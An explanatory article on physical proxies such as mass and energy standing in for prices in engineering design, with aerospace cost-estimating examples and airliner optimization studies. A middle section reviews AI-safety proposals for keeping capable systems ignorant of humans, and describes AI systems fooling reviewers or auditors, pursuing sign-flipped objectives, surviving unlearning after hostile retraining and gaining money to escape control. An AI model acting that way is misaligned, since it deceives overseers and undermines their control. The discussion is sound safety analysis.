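# Physical proxies for market prices in engineering design: mass, energy, chip area and part count

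## What does a price do in engineering design, and why would anyone leave it out?

In engineering design, a physical proxy is a measurable physical quantity used in place of a price or cost. Aerospace engineers use kilograms, chip designers use square millimetres of silicon, and energy analysts use joules. On an assembly line, the proxy may be the number of parts. Engineers mostly use proxies because they need to choose between designs before they have prices. Some AI safety researchers have added another reason, which is that a powerful AI system might be safer if it worked on technical problems and knew little about people.

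### A bracket in two metals

Suppose a company needs a flat metal arm that sticks out from a wall and holds a load at its tip. The arm is 200 mm long and 100 mm wide, the load is 160 newtons (roughly the weight of a 16 kg suitcase), and the tip may sag by at most 1 mm. The designer chooses the arm's thickness and whether to make it from steel or aluminium.

The sag limit is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable design has to meet. The objective is the quantity that the designer wants to make as small or as large as possible; here, let it be mass. An optimizer is a program that searches the possible designs for the one that scores best on the objective while meeting the constraints. For this arm the search is short, because beam theory gives the smallest thickness *t* that meets the limit:

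$$t = \left(\frac{4FL^3}{E\,b\,\delta}\right)^{1/3}$$

*F* is the load, *L* the length, *b* the width and *δ* the permitted sag. *E* is the stiffness of the metal, about 200 gigapascals for steel and 69 for aluminium. The steel arm has to be 6.4 mm thick and the aluminium one about 9 mm. But aluminium has only about a third of steel's density, so the aluminium arm weighs 0.49 kg, while the steel one weighs 1.0 kg. An optimizer that minimizes mass will choose aluminium for as long as the two metals keep their properties.

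Minimizing cost takes more information. Someone has to cut the arm to shape and weld it to a mounting plate, so each arm uses metal, machine time and labour. Kilograms can't be added to minutes, and adding minutes of machine time to minutes of labour gives a meaningless total, because giving up a minute on a milling machine is different from giving up a minute of a welder's day. Prices convert all these inputs into dollars, which can be added.

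The times and prices below are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Aluminium is usually faster to cut than steel but harder to weld. Steel costs 1 dollar per kilogram, aluminium 3 dollars per kilogram, and labour 0.50 dollars per minute.

| | Steel arm | Aluminium arm |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 1.00 kg | 0.49 kg |
| Machine time | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Labour | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Cost with machine time at 0.50 dollars a minute | 6.00 dollars | 6.97 dollars |
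| Cost with machine time at 2.00 dollars a minute | 15.00 dollars | 12.97 dollars |

At the lower machine rate, the steel arm is cheaper. If a large order from elsewhere fills the local machine shops and customers bid the rate up to 2 dollars a minute, the aluminium arm becomes cheaper. The switch happens at just under 1 dollar a minute. The higher rate reflects other people's demand for the machines, so that demand affects the designer's choice even if the designer never hears about the other order. A mass objective selects the same arm at both rates, because the arms themselves haven't changed.

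Prices also leave things out. If nobody charges the smelter for its smoke, the cost of the arm doesn't reflect it. So a physical quantity can conflict with a price and still measure something that matters.

### Estimator, target, unit of account

People use physical proxies as estimators, targets and units of account. Estimators are used to predict cost. For example, a space agency's budget office multiplies the mass of a planned satellite by what earlier satellites cost per kilogram. A target replaces cost as the thing to minimize. Aircraft designers commonly search for the lowest take-off gross weight, the aircraft's full weight at take-off, because they expect a lighter aircraft to be cheaper. A unit of account replaces money in exchange. The technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted engineers to run the North American economy, proposed giving people energy certificates to spend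 instead of dollars.

A proxy that does well in one of these jobs may do badly in another, as the bracket shows. Suppose the company has only ever made steel arms, and its records show that they cost about 6 dollars per kilogram. That figure is a good estimator for the next steel arm, but it predicts 2.94 dollars for the aluminium arm, which actually costs 6.97 dollars at the original prices. The rule worked because every arm in the records was steel. An optimizer that minimizes mass isn't limited to steel, so it will select the aluminium arm, for which the rule fails. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody aims at it.

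A proxy can be a good design target even if it estimates cost poorly, because a target only has to put designs in the right order. If the cost of every steel arm doubled, ranking the arms by mass would still give the correct order, but a budget based on last year's dollars per kilogram would cover only half the cost.

Serving as a unit of account is the hardest role for a proxy, because people who want different things must be able to use it to compare brackets with bread and haircuts, and prices in that unit must change when scarcity does. A price in joules would not have reflected what happened in the machine shops, because a minute of milling uses the same electricity whether the shop is idle or has a long queue.

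### The ordinary reasons for leaving prices out

Timing is probably the most common reason for leaving price out. Engineers settle a product's material and general layout before there is a drawing that a supplier could quote for, but they can calculate its mass from the geometry the same afternoon.

Metal prices also change daily, while an aircraft design can stay in production for decades, so the cheapest design at this year's prices may be the wrong one for most of that time. Prices vary by place too. Identical arms from factories in Germany and Vietnam have the same mass but different costs, because wages and electricity prices differ. An engineer who publishes a method for use everywhere will often prefer a measure that stays the same, such as mass.

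A price may also be secret. Suppliers negotiate in private, and chip manufacturers don't generally publish what each customer pays for a wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips. An outsider who can't see the contract can still measure a chip's area under a microscope.

Engineers can leave prices out of an optimization and still think they matter. Many bring money back in at a later stage, or keep it in reduced form through an exchange constant, such as the dollars worth spending to save one kilogram. Others use the optimizer to find a Pareto front, the set of designs that can't improve on one quantity without getting worse on another, and let a person choose among them.

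### Keeping a capable system away from people

The AI-safety reason for leaving prices out is a worry about what a very capable system could do with detailed knowledge of human beings. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one response, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that its computations stay on those problems. The hope is that the system would be very strong at technical work but much worse at tricking people, because it would have no detailed model of how they behave.

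Hubinger concedes that the best systems of this kind would probably, in the limit of training, have goals that put them at odds with humans, so the proposal depends on stopping such goals from forming in practice. Restricting the subject matter isn't enough, because a model that considers only technical problems could still build a second model that considers everything else. He suggests either preventing the model from running any optimization process of its own or making sure that any such process is "myopic", meaning that it judges an output by a fixed standard rather than by its consequences. He presents both as things to try and says that the right approach is somewhat unclear.

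He also acknowledges that a system limited to technical problems has far fewer applications, although he thinks protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic gains. Such a system couldn't help with research on aligning other AI systems with human intentions, since that work requires thinking about humans. It might even do harm by speeding up development of the technology used in powerful AI without making that AI any safer.

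For the case against modelling humans, Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). The essay illustrates its main argument with a design problem, in which an AI system plans the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first test it on made-up cities, and the plans look good. If the system has a model of what humans approve of, the plans may look good because they are good or because they suit the reviewers. If the system knows about transit but not about reviewers, the second explanation is much weaker, so good-looking plans are more likely to be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is a better test of a student who studied the material than of one who studied past papers.

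They also argue that any first system may contain bugs, and that the worst ones seem to be possible only when the system has information about people. In their toy example, the objective's sign is flipped, so the system pursues the opposite of what the developers meant. This is bad if the objective was solving puzzles and much worse if it was satisfying human preferences. Manipulation is a similar risk, because a system with an accurate picture of human psychology is already close to one that uses that picture against its owners.

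Kumar and Garrabrant's concessions matter more for engineering than their argument does. When reviewers reject bad plans, developers will adjust the system, so over many rounds the process still drifts towards plans that fool the reviewers, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker. Somebody also has to specify each useful task exactly without referring to people, and explicit specifications usually leave out things that people care about. Some information about people still gets through, since a transit network is for passengers and even an abstract puzzle has traces of whoever wrote it. Kumar and Garrabrant say they don't intend their arguments to be decisive.

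With a physical proxy, a designer can state a task that has no people in it, such as "minimize kilograms, with no more than 1 mm of sag." That task also leaves out the queue at the machine shop, which is the kind of omission the essay warns about.

Neither work discusses prices, however. Hubinger's account of STEM AI mentions economics only as a benefit the system might bring, and *Thoughts on Human Models* doesn't mention markets. Both are about knowledge of humans in general. Extending their argument to withholding prices is a fairly natural inference, since prices reflect what many people want and what they are short of. A system that learns prices therefore learns something about people, though maybe not much. From the jump in the machine rate, it could work out that other customers exist and are in a hurry, but that is far from knowing how to fool an auditor, which is the ability the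 proposals mainly try to keep out. The safety case for hiding prices therefore looks much weaker than the case for hiding psychology, and it is also unclear whether a system would stay ignorant of either.

Keeping a design program ignorant of people also limits how they can supervise it. If they grade only its results, the grades can come from a physics simulation and need contain little information about the graders. If they also grade its reasoning, which is often how people catch a system that gets good results for bad reasons, their judgements become part of the training, and the system picks up information about how they think.

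More recent work also restricts what a system knows, but it restricts other kinds of knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ties risk to three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, and holds that systems with all three are the hardest to control. It counts AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as easy to control because it is very capable in one narrow domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. To limit what a general model knows, the document describes filtering the training data and "machine unlearning", which suppresses a capability after the model has acquired it. The evidence on these methods is mixed. In a 2025 experiment it cites, by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as the baseline methods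 that developers apply after the main training. But the best tamper-resistant unlearning failed after several hundred steps of hostile retraining, and researchers don't yet know which kinds of capability filtering works for.

These methods mostly target biological and cyber knowledge, with no mention of prices. The closest the document comes to economics is listing earning or seizing money among the abilities that could help a system escape control, which concerns what a system does, not whether it knows the cost of aluminium. It also notes that developers often train modern systems on web-scale data. Such data includes economics textbooks and shopping pages, so STEM AI as Hubinger described it would need to start from different data.

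Reliability is another motive for narrow systems. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for language models that specialize in a single domain, such as a structural analysis model trained on validated physics simulations. The paper counts such a model's inability to answer questions outside its field as an advantage, because general models tend to answer confidently whether or not their answers are reliable. A specialized model might well contain no information about prices, but only as a side effect of its narrow training.

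A separate line of work withholds goals from an AI system rather than knowledge. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for "Scientist AI", a system that makes honest predictions about the world and pursues no goals of its own. LawZero is a nonprofit in Montréal, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the team behind the paper. This approach does not require keeping the system away from people or price lists.

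## How well does mass predict what an aircraft or rocket costs?

Mass is more useful for estimating cost than as a substitute for it. For similar products from similar organizations, an estimate based on mass is typically within a factor of about two of the actual cost. The error can be much larger when a different kind of organization does the work. When engineers redesign a product to make it lighter, the estimate falls, but the actual cost can rise.

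### Fitting an equation to old projects

A cost-estimating relationship is an equation fitted to past projects that predicts cost from technical quantities such as mass. To build one, an analyst collects the masses and costs of finished projects, converts the costs to dollars of a single year, and looks for a curve that runs through the points. The usual choice in aerospace is a power law:

$$C = a\,M^{b}$$

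The model relates cost *C* to mass *M* by a power law, *C* = *aMᵇ*. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln *C* = ln *a* + *b* ln *M*, so the analyst can find *a* and *b* by ordinary least squares. *Parametric Cost Analysis* (Dean, 1989) gives the general version, which multiplies in more terms for factors such as the number of units, the date, or whether the spacecraft carries people.

*NASA Project Cost Estimating Capability* (Alford and Prince, 2016) gives an example based on 12 past adapters, the structures that join parts of a rocket. The fitted formula predicts design and development cost as 0.45 times weight to the power 0.83, so doubling the weight raises the predicted cost by 78%. Weight accounts for 69% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the standard error implies that about two-thirds of actual costs should lie between half and twice the prediction.

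The most expensive adapter in that sample cost 29 times as much as the cheapest, so an estimate accurate to within a factor of two is useful for setting a budget. It is little help in choosing between two adapters that differ in weight by 10%, because the equation predicts a cost difference of about 8%, which is far smaller than the scatter.

Adding other inputs to mass can reduce the error. For the system that keeps a robotic spacecraft pointed the right way, Alford and Prince combine mass with design time, radiation, operating environment and launch year, which reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.6. In their model, a system launched in 2014 costs 88% more than one launched in 1996 when every other input, including mass, is the same.

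All such equations assume that the factors that drove cost in the past will continue to do so. GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods*, a guide from the US government's auditors, says analysts should test an equation on projects left out of the fit and shouldn't use it far outside the range of its data. The guide's example is an equation for the cost of installing computer workstations, based on sites with 7 to 47 of them, which gives $82,800 for a site with none.

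### A single equation for planetary hardware

NASA's Advanced Missions Cost Model is a cost-estimating relationship for the earliest stage of planning, when engineers may know little about a system except its rough mass. Jones (2003), in *Equivalent Mass versus Life Cycle Cost for Life Support Technology Selection*, explains how it works. The inputs are mass, the number of units, the type of mission, the hardware's generation (a measure of heritage, meaning how much of the design comes from earlier projects) and a rating for difficulty. For a single unit of first-generation hardware of average difficulty on a crewed planetary mission, the equation reduces to

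$$C = 10.59\,M^{0.66}$$

Here *C* is the cost of development and production in millions of 1999 dollars, and *M* is the mass in kilograms without propellant. For a 100 kg item, 100 to the power 0.66 is 20.9, so the estimate is about $221 million. For a 1,000 kg item it is about $1.01 billion. An item with ten times the mass costs about 4.6 times as much, so the cost per kilogram falls from $2.2 million to $1.0 million.

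The correction factors then adjust this figure. A second unit adds 50% to the total, and a second-generation design costs 78% as much as a new one. A very difficult development triples the estimate and a very easy one cuts it to a third, so the difficulty rating alone can change the estimate ninefold. Mass would have to change roughly 28-fold to have the same effect.

Jones also gives a low-cost example of four 100 kg units for a space habitat, with a second-generation design and very low difficulty. Together they cost roughly $40 million, or $100,000 per kilogram. The first-generation planetary item also weighs 100 kg but costs 22 times as much per kilogram.

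A cost estimate starts from mass but also depends heavily on the other inputs. Jones calls difficulty the most subjective of these. Unlike mass, someone has to judge it, taking into account materials, manufacturing processes, the number of parts, the schedule, the number of organizations involved and even the developer's culture.

### Thirty-four military airframes

There is more data on aircraft than on crewed planetary missions. RAND, a research institute that works for the US Air Force among others, has published cost models for airframes since the 1960s. In *Parametric Equations for Estimating Aircraft Airframe Costs*, Large, Campbell and Cates (1976) concluded that weight and speed explained differences in cost better than any other objective measures.

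In *Aircraft Airframe Cost Estimating Relationships*, Hess and Romanoff (1987) updated the equations for estimating airframe cost, using data from 34 military aircraft that first flew between 1948 and 1978. They chose empty weight and speed as the basic inputs for the whole sample, but used only airframe weight for fighters.

Splitting the sample by aircraft type, in the hope of more accurate equations, leaves very few aircraft in each part. Hess and Romanoff had eight bombers and transports, and couldn't find an acceptable equation for the total cost or for any component of it. The group was also very mixed. The C-5 transport was about twice the size of the next largest aircraft, and the B-58 bomber flew at twice the speed of sound while the other seven were subsonic. They advised going back to the equations fitted to all types together, or reasoning from a similar aircraft.

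At RAND, Hess and Romanoff estimated engineering, tooling, manufacturing labour and quality control in hours, then multiplied the hours by wage and overhead rates. These four items made up about three-quarters of the cost of an average bomber or transport programme of 100 aircraft. For most of the cost, then, they were using weight and speed to predict hours, another physical quantity, rather than a price. That kept inflation out of the fit, but it also hid differences in overhead, since a factory that replaces workers with expensive machinery needs fewer hours but isn't necessarily cheaper.

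### One rocket, four estimates

RAND's equations describe military aircraft from established contractors. In 2010 NASA tried to estimate the cost of a rocket from a less familiar kind of developer, SpaceX's Falcon 9, using the NASA–Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM). *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)* (McAfee, Culver and Naderi, 2011) reports that the model's database then contained 149 missions, none of them commercial.

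NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives four cost estimates, all in 2010 dollars. The first two used data SpaceX supplied in autumn 2010. NASA staff then visited the company, corrected the inputs and ran the cost model again.

| Assumptions | Mass | Flight units included | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data, traditional NASA development | 45,600 lb | 1 | $3,977 million |
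| Initial data, more commercial development | 45,600 lb | 1 | $1,695 million |
| Revised data, cost-plus contract | 45,586 lb | 2 | $1,383 million |
| Revised data, fixed-price contract | 45,586 lb | 2 | $443 million |

(The detailed breakdown of the second estimate adds up to $1,659 million, so somebody may have swapped two digits.)

The highest estimate is nine times the lowest, although the mass differs by only 14 pounds. The first two estimates use the same hardware data, but the second is $2.3 billion lower because NASA changed the model's settings from its own way of working to a more commercial one.

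The estimate fell further after NASA revised its data. NASA had learned that the rocket used more off-the-shelf hardware, and took more from the earlier Falcon 1, than the initial information suggested. It also found that some of the structure's weight had been counted as electronics. Electronics cost more per pound than structure, so this kind of error can inflate an estimate even when the total mass is correct. The estimated development cost fell from $3,584 million in the traditional estimate to $925 million in the revised cost-plus one. The total fell by nearly two-thirds, even though the revised estimate included an extra test rocket.

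Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's expenses plus a fee, while under a fixed-price contract the contractor bears any overrun. About half of the gap between the two revised estimates comes from what NASA counted. The cost-plus estimate includes $483 million for the fee, programme support and contingency, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without those items, the cost-plus estimate would be $900 million. The other half of the gap comes from assumptions about management. The fixed-price case has no government oversight, stable requirements, and an efficient, lean team.

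SpaceX reported spending about $300 million to develop the Falcon 9 and about $90 million on the earlier Falcon 1, which contributed to the larger rocket. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* quotes NASA's report that it had verified these costs. Even if all of the Falcon 1 spending counts, the traditional estimate was about ten times too high, and the first commercial-style estimate was more than four times too high.

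The $443 million commercial-style estimate is much closer. McAfee and colleagues report that it came within 13% of the Space Act Agreement figure, the agreement being the kind of partnership under which SpaceX developed the rocket. They take this as a sign that NAFCOM can handle different development environments when analysts use its settings properly. The evidence is weak, though, because SpaceX's costs were already public when NASA revised the inputs, and analysts can usually adjust a model with enough settings to match an answer they have seen.

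NASA also didn't analyze the cost difference in detail or establish why the rocket was so cheap. SpaceX gave three reasons: a small workforce, well-used infrastructure, and little subcontracting. It estimated that every dollar of work sent outside the company cost between $3 and $5, because of subcontractors' overhead and profit. All three reasons concern how SpaceX organized the work, which the rocket's mass doesn't reflect.

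### Making one product lighter

A more basic problem, even if the organization stays the same, is that the equations describe how cost varies between finished products, not how the cost of one product changes when its designers reduce its mass.

In the Advanced Missions Cost Model, cost scales with mass to the power 0.66, so halving the mass cuts the predicted cost by 37%. But reducing weight usually adds cost, because it requires better materials, finer machining, or more analysis and testing to justify smaller safety margins.

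Jones illustrates this with a pump that weighs 10 kg and costs $1,000 off the shelf. Suppose that shipping it to a very remote site costs $100,000 per kilogram, or $1 million in total. Cutting the weight to 4 kg would reduce the shipping cost to $400,000, so the redesign would pay for itself as long as the new pump cost less than about $600,000. The buyer might sensibly spend hundreds of times the original price on a pump that weighs 60% less, whereas an equation with an exponent of 0.66 would predict that the lighter pump costs 45% less.

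A simple model shows how a good correlation can give such a bad answer. Let *S* be the size of the job a product does, such as the flow through a pump, and let *r* be the mass used per unit of that job, so that *M* = *rS*. Suppose the true cost is

$$C = k\,S^{a}\,r^{-b}$$

with *a* and *b* both positive. Bigger jobs cost more, and so does lighter construction for a given job. If past products all had about the same *r*, their masses differed only because they did bigger or smaller jobs, and a fit to the records will find that cost rises as mass to the power *a*. A designer who halves the mass of one product keeps *S* the same and halves *r*, which multiplies the cost by 2 to the power *b*. If *a* is 0.66 and *b* is, say, 0.5, the fitted equation predicts a saving of 37% and the actual cost goes up by 41%.

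Real products vary in both respects, so a fit to their data mixes the two effects. Some weight savings are also free, as when an engineer removes an unnecessary part. A designer can't tell from the records alone which kind of saving is available.

If a cost equation's only input is mass, and predicted cost always rises with mass, then an optimizer minimizing predicted cost will choose the lightest design, the same one it would choose by minimizing mass. Separate equations for structure and electronics would help a little, because they assign different costs per kilogram. But within each category, a lighter design would still have a lower predicted cost, however expensive the weight reduction was.

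### Why estimators still use weight

Cost estimators have argued about these problems for decades. *Cost and Weight* (Webb, 1993) describes two main complaints. One is that a positive correlation between weight and cost seems to rule out designs that accept extra weight to save money, such as by using cheaper materials or larger margins. The other is that equations based on old programmes carry old business practices forward. If those programmes were expensive, the estimate for the next one will be high, and managers will budget accordingly.

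Webb thinks both complaints come largely from misuse. He argues that analysts should compare alternatives only at equal performance and adjust the equation when the material or manufacturing process changes. A new way of working is also easier to believe in when the estimate starts from historical data and shows each departure from it. This is a reasonable defence of weight as a starting point, but for the choices a designer cares about, such as steel or aluminium, the answer comes from the adjustment rather than the weight.

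Dean's team at NASA compared the estimated costs of several launch vehicles built with very different technologies and found that they hardly varied for the same payload. Dean tentatively suggested that the energy needed to reach orbit largely fixes the cost, leaving designers little room to change it. But most of the estimates came from PRICE H, a commercial model whose basic inputs, according to Jones, are the mass of the electronics and the mass of the structure, so some of the similarity may have come from the model. The Falcon 9 figures suggest that there was more room to change costs than Dean thought, although much of it was in management rather than in the vehicle.

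Weight can help reveal when a cost estimate is too optimistic. According to GAO, the programme office for the Advanced Extremely High Frequency system, a US military communications satellite, assumed in 2004 that it could deliver ten times the capacity of its predecessor at half the weight and half the cost. It estimated a cost of about $6 billion. Independent analysts at the Pentagon estimated $8.7 billion, using weight records from earlier satellites, which showed that engineers could reduce weight or increase capacity but not both at once. By then the contractor's own data showed that the satellite's weight had more than doubled since the programme began.

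The records were useful because they connected weight to what a satellite could do. The case also shows that early estimates of mass can be badly wrong. If cost scales with mass to the power of 0.66, doubling the mass raises the predicted cost by 58%, before any error in the equation. *What is Wrong with Space System Cost Models?*, by Keller, Componation and Collopy (2012), reports that US space programmes cost 45% more than their estimates. Mass growth may be part of the reason. They complain that analysts keep adjusting a 50-year-old model based on mass.

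NASA has tried to improve its estimates by adding inputs that capture what mass leaves out. The cost model NAFCOM gained its first equations that didn't rely on weight in 1999, and by 2002 it had equations with several inputs for every subsystem. By 2016 NASA was replacing the model. The reasons Alford and Prince list include inputs with no statistical significance, equations that gave nonsensical results, and subjective ratings that explained much of the cost but had little documentation on how to assign them.

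Estimators disagree about those ratings. In *Smarter than an Algorithm*, Prince (2020) defends his earlier view that they are tempting because they make a model fit its data better, but that they do so by explaining away random noise. He acknowledges that most of his friends in the profession think he's wrong and consider judgement indispensable for estimating spacecraft costs.

For rockets and crewed vehicles, the replacement mostly went back to weight. Alford and Prince describe 43 subsystem equations based on about 34 past systems, and nearly all the equations use weight as the only input. The developers had tried other inputs, but with so few data points these predicted poorly, and some fits implied that more complex hardware cost less. So they kept weight and published, for each past system, the ratio of its actual cost to its predicted cost. An analyst can apply the ratio from a similar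 system, but the ratio doesn't explain why that system cost what it did.

That replacement, the Project Cost Estimating Capability, is still NASA's primary sponsored tool of this kind for spacecraft, according to NASA's *PCEC* page as of mid-2026. It runs in Excel and has separate sets of equations for robotic spacecraft and for crewed and launch vehicles. Companies can also buy commercial software, such as Galorath's space cost models, which come with an AI tool that produces estimates from plain-language requests. The AI tool makes estimates easier to request, but it doesn't by itself improve the cost records they are based on.

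Other current work tries to measure technical maturity directly. Kyle Coughlin's 2026 paper in ICEAA's *Journal of Cost Analysis and Parametrics* describes a model from the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that advises the US government on space programmes. The model uses NASA's records of past technology projects to calculate the probability that a technology will move from one readiness level to another within a given time. This probability could replace some of the judgement now used in a difficulty rating.

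## What changes when an aircraft is optimized for weight instead of cost?

Aircraft designers use weight as a target as well as an estimator. Minimizing weight leads them to a different aircraft than minimizing cost would. But in the most detailed comparison covered here, choosing the number of engines by weight added 1% or less to an airliner's cost. That comparison probably omits some of the cost of saving weight. In steel building frames, where engineers have priced the labour separately, the lightest design can cost twice as much as the cheapest.

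### One airliner, five objectives

Vicki Johnson made this comparison at NASA's Langley Research Center in *Optimizing Conceptual Aircraft Designs for Minimum Life Cycle Cost* (1989). She added a model of life-cycle cost to FLOPS, a design program that could already search for the aircraft with the lowest take-off gross weight or fuel burn. She then ran it on three classes of airliner: 100 passengers over 1,000 nautical miles, 200 over 2,500, and 500 over 4,500. The optimizer could change the wing's shape and size, the engines' thrust and the gross weight, but cruise speed was fixed within each class.

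Most of the visible change was in the wing. A long, narrow wing (one with a high aspect ratio) has less drag for the same lift, so it saves fuel, but it is more expensive to build. For the 200-seat airliner, the wing was smallest and stubbiest when Johnson minimized acquisition cost, which covers development and production. It grew larger and more slender as she switched to minimizing take-off weight, then life-cycle cost, then direct operating cost (fuel, maintenance, crew and so on), and finally fuel burned.

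This order makes sense given what each objective includes. Acquisition cost depends mainly on structural weight, so minimizing it favours a small wing, while minimizing fuel favours an efficient wing regardless of its weight. Take-off weight includes both structure and fuel, and life-cycle cost includes both buying and running the aircraft, so both objectives fall in between. This is why take-off weight is a fairly good substitute for life-cycle cost.

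Fuel was a much worse substitute for cost. The minimum-fuel airliner had the highest take-off weight and acquisition cost of the five designs. Both it and the airliner with the lowest acquisition cost had very high life-cycle costs, while the other three were cheaper over their lifetimes.

### Two engines or four

Johnson also optimized each class with two, three and four engines. The three-engine versions never had the lowest weight or life-cycle cost, so the table leaves them out.

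| Class | Engines | Take-off gross weight | Fuel per flight | Life-cycle cost per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short range | 4 | 86,705 lb | 12,402 lb | $114.50 million |
| Short range | 2 | 90,064 lb | 13,541 lb | $114.14 million |
| Medium range | 4 | 201,616 lb | 39,686 lb | $173.11 million |
| Medium range | 2 | 218,086 lb | 41,784 lb | $171.32 million |
| Medium-to-long range | 4 | 753,658 lb | 251,055 lb | $395.40 million |
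| Medium-to-long range | 2 | 948,147 lb | 327,932 lb | $457.42 million |

A designer who minimized take-off weight, empty weight or fuel would choose four engines in every class of aircraft, but one who minimized life-cycle cost would choose two for short and medium range and four only for the largest aircraft.

Four engines save weight because an airliner has to be able to keep flying after one engine fails. A twin then loses half its thrust, so it needs more to begin with. The medium-range twin has 20% more thrust than the four-engine version. But maintenance cost depends much more on the number of engines than on their size. The four-engine medium-range aircraft is about $1 million cheaper to buy and $2.6 million more expensive to operate.

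Choosing an aircraft design by weight instead of cost raises life-cycle cost by 0.3% at short range and 1.0% at medium range, and doesn't raise it at the longest range. The medium-range twin is 8% heavier than its rival but costs less, so choosing by weight means building the more expensive design, though the difference is small. Across the 400 aircraft that Johnson assumed the manufacturer would build, 1% comes to about $700 million, which an airline would notice but which wouldn't make the aircraft a bad one.

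There are two reasons to think the real loss from a weight target could be larger. One is that every aircraft in the table already has a wing optimized for life-cycle cost. The penalties therefore cover only the wrong number of engines, not the wrong wing as well. (Johnson repeated the exercise with aircraft optimized for take-off weight and says that the results were identical, but she gives no separate cost figures.)

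The other, more serious reason is that using Johnson's model to test whether weight tracks cost is partly circular. The model calculates the cost of developing an airframe from its weight, its speed and the number built, and the cost of producing it mainly from weight and number built. Like other weight-based cost models, it tends to give a lighter airframe a lower cost, even if saving the weight was expensive. As one would expect, the airliner with the lowest acquisition cost also had the lowest empty weight.

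Dean's *Reduce Cost by Reducing Weight?* gives an example of how reducing weight can raise cost. Suppose structure costs 1 unit per pound and avionics, the aircraft's electronics, cost 25. A designer removes 10 pounds of structure, then adds a pound of avionics to control the flimsier airframe. The aircraft is now 9 pounds lighter but costs 15 units more. Dean made up the prices, though he considers them somewhat representative. He makes the same point about composite parts, which are usually lighter than aluminium ones but more expensive unless the designer also reduces the number of parts.

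Johnson's program could include extra costs of this kind only if the user entered them by hand. In one test she assumed a better aerofoil and smoother airflow over 40% of the aircraft's surfaces, then raised the related development, manufacturing and operating costs by 0, 20 or 40%. These improvements greatly reduced take-off weight. They also reduced life-cycle cost at a 20% surcharge but not at 40%, and she put break-even at around 30%. An optimizer that minimized weight would select them at any surcharge.

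### Fuel at two dollars a gallon

When Johnson raised the fuel price from her baseline of $0.50 a gallon to $2.00, the aircraft optimized for life-cycle cost and the one optimized for direct operating cost both had more slender wings and cost more to buy. The wing with the lowest direct operating cost became almost identical to the minimum-fuel wing. The minimum-fuel airliner, which had been one of the worst choices at the baseline price, now had a life-cycle cost not much above the lowest.

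The minimum-weight airliner stayed the same, because its objective doesn't include a fuel price. Take-off weight counts a pound of fuel and a pound of airframe equally. But an airline buys the airframe once and the fuel for every flight, so their relative importance depends on the fuel price and how long the aircraft will fly. At $0.50 a gallon and a 14-year life, counting them equally happened to give a wing fairly close to the cheapest one. Take-off weight may therefore have performed well in 1989 partly because of the fuel price Johnson started with.

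She also tried an eight-year life, with a higher resale value at the end. Saving fuel then mattered less than a low purchase price, and the cost-optimized wings became less slender. This change wouldn't affect wings optimized for weight either.

### The 88-degree wing

In one of the minimum-fuel runs, the program produced a design for a medium-range airliner with an aspect ratio of 26, a span of 225 feet and wings swept back by 88 degrees, almost parallel to the fuselage. Johnson traced this to an error in how the wing-weight equation accounted for sweep. The optimizer selected the design because the equation gave it the wrong weight, which improved its score. The runs worked after she corrected the equation.

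Taper, the ratio of the wing's width at the tip to its width at the root, had a similar problem. It went to nearly zero for every aircraft because the program didn't properly connect the aerodynamics of a pointed wing to its weight. Johnson stopped optimizing taper and set its value by hand.

A physical objective is therefore not automatically safer from this kind of error than a financial one, but it was easier to optimize. The runs for take-off weight and fuel generally converged without trouble, while those for life-cycle cost and direct operating cost usually missed the best design the first time, and Johnson had to restart them at least once.

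Some errors of this kind are harder to spot than an 88-degree wing. In *Wing Configuration Impact on Design Optimums for a Subsonic Passenger Transport*, a later study at the same NASA centre, Wells minimized the take-off weight of an aircraft much like the Boeing 737-800. The optimized design was almost 20,000 pounds lighter than the starting point, and its wing was 21 feet longer but only 200 pounds heavier. Wells explains that the weight equations underestimated how much weight a high aspect ratio adds, and that the real aircraft probably had to meet requirements missing from his model. The model also had no penalty for flutter, a dangerous vibration that tends to affect long, thin wings. A reviewer without a good idea of what wings weigh could easily accept the design.

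Better search methods haven't solved the problem. In *Regularized infill criteria for multi-objective Bayesian optimization with application to aircraft design* (2025), the airliner with the lowest empty weight had a compact wing close to a delta. According to the paper, the simplified models were at the limit of their validity for that shape.

### Five physical targets

Johnson compared physical objectives with financial ones. Wells compared five physical objectives with each other, all for an airliner carrying 160 passengers over 2,875 nautical miles. These are his results for a conventional low wing:

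| Objective | Take-off gross weight | Empty weight | Fuel for the trip | Lift-to-drag ratio | Wingspan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest take-off gross weight | 154,100 lb | 86,600 lb | 24,200 lb | 25.0 | 133 ft |
| Lowest empty weight | 158,000 lb | 84,200 lb | 29,500 lb | 20.2 | 114 ft |
| Lowest fuel | 166,300 lb | 100,000 lb | 22,900 lb | 29.7 | 169 ft |
| Highest lift-to-drag ratio | 189,500 lb | 121,500 lb | 24,100 lb | 32.9 | 198 ft |
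| Lowest drag coefficient | 186,500 lb | 107,000 lb | 35,300 lb | 19.4 | 208 ft |

The heaviest of the five designs weighs 23% more than the lightest, although all five objectives sound reasonable. The aircraft with the lowest drag coefficient burns the most fuel, 54% more than the minimum-fuel design. A drag coefficient is drag divided by wing area and by the pressure of the oncoming air, so the optimizer could reduce it by making the wing enormous, even though this increased the actual drag. The aircraft with the best lift-to-drag ratio doesn't burn the least fuel either, because achieving that ratio requires a much heavier wing.

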